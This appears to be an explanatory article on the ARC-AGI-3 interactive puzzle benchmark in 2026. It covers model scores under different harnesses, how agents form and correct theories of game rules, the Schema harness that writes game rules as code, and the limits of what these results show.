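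These games test a model's ability to correct its beliefs in ways that a fixed list of questions can't. When researchers gave models a sentence naming the wrong director of a film, a model could follow the new evidence simply by accepting whatever it read. LS20 provides no such sentence, but a player with the wrong idea about a tile will sooner or later reach the goal and find it closed. The player also has to choose which evidence to collect, and each observation uses an action, so slow learning lowers the score. Later levels add new mechanics, which can expose a theory that worked only on level 1. A model is also unlikely to have memorised the solutions, because official scores come from games that the foundation doesn't publish.

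### From half a percent to 100 percent

A model plays through a harness, the software that manages its memory, its tools and its view of the game. ARC Prize now reports results for two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The scores below are for unpublished games. They come from ARC Prize's reports, its *Results* page and, for the latest Standard runs, Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

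| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| May | GPT-5.5 | 0.4% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

Smaller models score far lower. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 2.8 percent in October, and Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 2.6 percent in November. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is in between, at 72.4 percent. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* combines results from both harnesses, so part of the gap may come from the test conditions.

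### Mistaking a new game for an old one

ARC Prize staff used coding agents to review 160 replays from the spring for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, then checked the findings by hand. Most often, the models noticed what an action did but didn't turn this into a rule they could use. In a game called CD82, Claude Opus 4.7 had seen by its sixth step that one key turned a container and another dipped it in paint. It never worked out that it should turn the container before dipping it in order to reproduce a pattern shown on the screen.

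The models also mistook new games for ones they knew from training. GPT-5.5 played LS20 as if it were Breakout, the arcade game with a bat and a ball, and elsewhere it saw Tetris, Frogger and Pong. In Smith's terms, it registered the board as a game it already knew, then used its actions to test that game's rules. The models that kept treating walls as obstacles in Baba Is You made a similar mistake.

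Winning a level sometimes hurt an agent's play on the next one. Opus finished the first level of KA59 in 37 actions while working from the false theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level could be won despite this error. The second level required matching shapes and pushing them, but Opus kept clicking on the targets and never recovered.

The two models tended to fail differently. Opus settled quickly on a theory and held on to it even when it was wrong. GPT-5.5 often mentioned the right idea but moved on to another before acting on it.

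By September, Astra was writing notes in a shorthand it made up as it played. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* quotes "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which records the player's position, what it is carrying and which way it faces. Another note lists changes to two coloured mechanisms in the order Astra planned to make them. This precision helps with correction, because the first note is wrong if the player is anywhere but (24,20), while "near the goal" would fit many positions. With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels.

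### Keeping the reasons for a move

OpenAI's staff wondered why GPT-5.6 Sol, which had finished a Pokémon game, did so badly on these puzzles. They found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. The harness kept Sol's past moves and some brief notes, but not the plans and insights that had led to them. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, it also dropped the oldest messages.

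When OpenAI kept Sol's reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the same weights, and it produced about a sixth as much text. A player that has forgotten its theory of the rules can't notice that the result of its latest move contradicts it, so it has to work out the game again.

Astra's results support the same conclusion. Under the Standard harness, its score ranged from 17.5 to 62.7 percent, depending on how much reasoning the testers allowed. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7 and 99.9 percent at every reasoning setting.

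The foundation had good reason to refuse originally to count results from special harnesses, since they may measure what the designer knows about particular games. Researchers it hired had built harnesses around three of the public games and then tried them on the rest. With one harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0 to 97.1 percent on a variant of one game, but it scored 0 on another game with or without the harness. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, after OpenAI published its figures, Chollet ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark but accepted general settings available to every customer. This distinction seems right, because retained reasoning contains only what the model has worked out for itself, and a person who forgot the reason for every move would play badly too.

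### Writing the rules as a program

A harness can also supply a method. Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, had models write the rules of each game as a computer program and test it against everything that had happened so far. The program P has the form

(ô_{t+1}, z_{t+1}) = P(z_t, o_t, a_t)

where o_t is the board at step t, a_t is the action, and ô_{t+1} is the board that the program predicts next. The remaining term, z_t, holds anything the program has to remember that the board doesn't show. Play goes like this:

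1. The model writes or revises P.
2. The harness replays every recorded move through P and lists the predictions that were wrong.
3. When the program fits the record, the model has the harness search inside it for a series of actions that reaches the goal. This uses no actions in the real game.
4. The harness carries out the plan one action at a time and compares each result with the prediction. At the first mismatch it drops the rest of the plan and shows the model what happened.

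On the third level of LS20, for example, the program predicts that the key will stay orange, but the key turns blue, so the program accounts for 138 of the 139 recorded moves. The model adds a rule for the tile that changed the colour, and a new replay confirms that the program fits all 139.

Replaying the whole record guards against repairs that break something else. In a version without this check, the model revised its program for a game called AR25 and improved its predictions on the current level, but the program's agreement with the whole record fell from 97.7 to 65.2 percent.

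With Schema, Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent on the public games, compared with 58.7 percent in Claude Code, Anthropic's ordinary coding harness. To see which parts mattered, Zeng and colleagues removed them one at a time and had the older Claude Opus 4.8 play the ten hardest games:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| No replay of the record | 62.3% |
| No search for plans | 59.2% |
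| Rules in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No checking while a plan is under way | 52.4% |

Checking predictions during a plan mattered most. On the second level of LS20, the version without this check assumed that the player could use refuelling stations repeatedly, although each works only once. It continued for 42 actions after its first failed prediction, went back to a spent station and ran out of energy. Replaying the record can't always prevent this mistake. If the player has used each station only once, a program with reusable stations and one with single-use stations fit the record equally well, and only a second visit to a station can tell them apart.

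The foundation warns against reading much into scores on the public games, because anyone designing a harness can study them. Zeng and colleagues' results on DiG-bench are better evidence. Other researchers published this set of text games in August, four months after Astra's training data ends. At medium reasoning effort, Astra won 11 of the 21 public games in a basic harness and 19 with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 in the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. In MazeBench, a much larger game, Astra learned that a player on ice slides until something stops it. About 25,000 actions later, it used the rule to plan a 38-step route through a new ice maze, and every prediction it made on the route was correct. Astra's weights didn't change during the game, so it had kept the rule in the program.

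### Rules without tests

Less capable systems often skip the step that Schema enforces. In *Guessing Without Momentum*, Aioanei, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026) studied Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model that they ran in compressed form. AI agents analysed 50 plays in which the model had got stuck. The model had stated a rule in all 50, but had properly tested it before relying on it in only 11. It had tested part of the rule in 25 and none of it in 14.

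Those numbers are uncertain. When the researchers repeated the reading on 32 of the plays, the agents found a test in 21 of them, whereas the first reading had found one in 8. Counting the programs the model wrote is more reliable, although it misses checks the model made in other ways. In 100 earlier plays, the model wrote 9,170 different programs. Of these, 145 predicted the next state of the game, and only six of those compared their predictions with what happened.

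One play of LS20 shows why success can be a poor test of a theory. Stepping on a white plus on the floor rotates the key, but the model thought it had collected the plus like a coin. The key now happened to match the goal, so the goal opened when the model reached it, as it would have whichever theory was true. Several moves later the model corrected itself, writing that "the plus was NEVER collected". A person at the same point stepped back onto the plus, which spoiled the match but showed again what the tile did. In 9 of 18 human plays, the player rotated the key again before entering the goal. Aioanei and colleagues suggest a drive to understand as one explanation, but accept that people may have gone back for other reasons.

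The researchers also trained the model to check its rules. Among replies that stated a rule as code, the share that tested it against the record rose from 18 to 82 percent. But on 30 games kept out of training, the model completed 55 levels, down from 141. It may have run out of time, because each game had a time limit and the typical reply was now more than three times as long. Every training example also contained a check, so the model could not learn when to leave one out.

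This bears on whether training could keep a system looking for errors as effectively as caring about the truth would. Here, training led to many more checks but did not teach the agents which were worth making. The games aren't a fair test, though, because the scoring discourages curiosity. Stepping back onto the plus uses up actions, and a player who only wants to win has no reason to do it once the goal will open.

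Skipping tests is not a fixed limit of this model either. Frieder's *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (2026) describes a system, built on the same base model, that tests hypotheses in short runs of actions and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and the ideas it has ruled out. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the foundation's competition, where the best entry from Aioanei and colleagues scored 34.38. The two systems differ in many other ways, including further training, so the gap can't be attributed to better testing alone. Aioanei and colleagues also restarted four failed plays from a point before the end, ten times each and without any help, and the model completed the level in 19 of the 40 attempts. A single failed replay is therefore weak evidence that a model can't do something, which is also a reason for caution about the spring replays.

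### Exact boards and familiar puzzles

The best systems now find and correct their own mistakes within a game, usually in fewer actions than people need. That is strong evidence against the view that they can only repeat what worked in training. It is less clear how far this ability extends beyond games like these.

Developers may have trained newer models on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format became public. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 improved much less on Witness, a private set of interactive puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, than on ARC-AGI-3. On one Witness game that combined rules in an unusual way, it did worse than Opus 4.8. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize replied that one bad game may be an isolated setback, since Opus 4.8 also beat Opus 5 on some ARC-AGI-3 games. Ning later agreed that the model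 had improved more broadly, but by far less. Practice on similar puzzles may well explain part of the rise in official scores. It is less likely to explain Astra's results on DiG-bench, which has a different format and came out after Astra's training data ends.

The games are also much tidier than most of the world. ARC Prize acknowledges that their rules are deterministic and their goals closed-ended. Schema depends on the rules being deterministic, because only then does a single wrong prediction prove that the program contains an error. If a working key sometimes jammed in the game with the locked chest, a program that always predicted success would fail its check each time, and the agent would have to weigh several failures. A robot would also have to decide which differences count as a mismatch, because two camera images of the same kitchen are never identical.

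Harnesses differ in how much they contribute to an agent's performance. In Schema, the harness detects the mismatch and stops the plan, and the model repairs the program, so the model does only part of the correction. A model can also build such checks itself. When the foundation gave Astra a place to run code during a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program that compared its predictions with what it observed. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 81.2 percent on the Standard harness, which offers neither code nor retained reasoning, so much of the ability must belong to the model.
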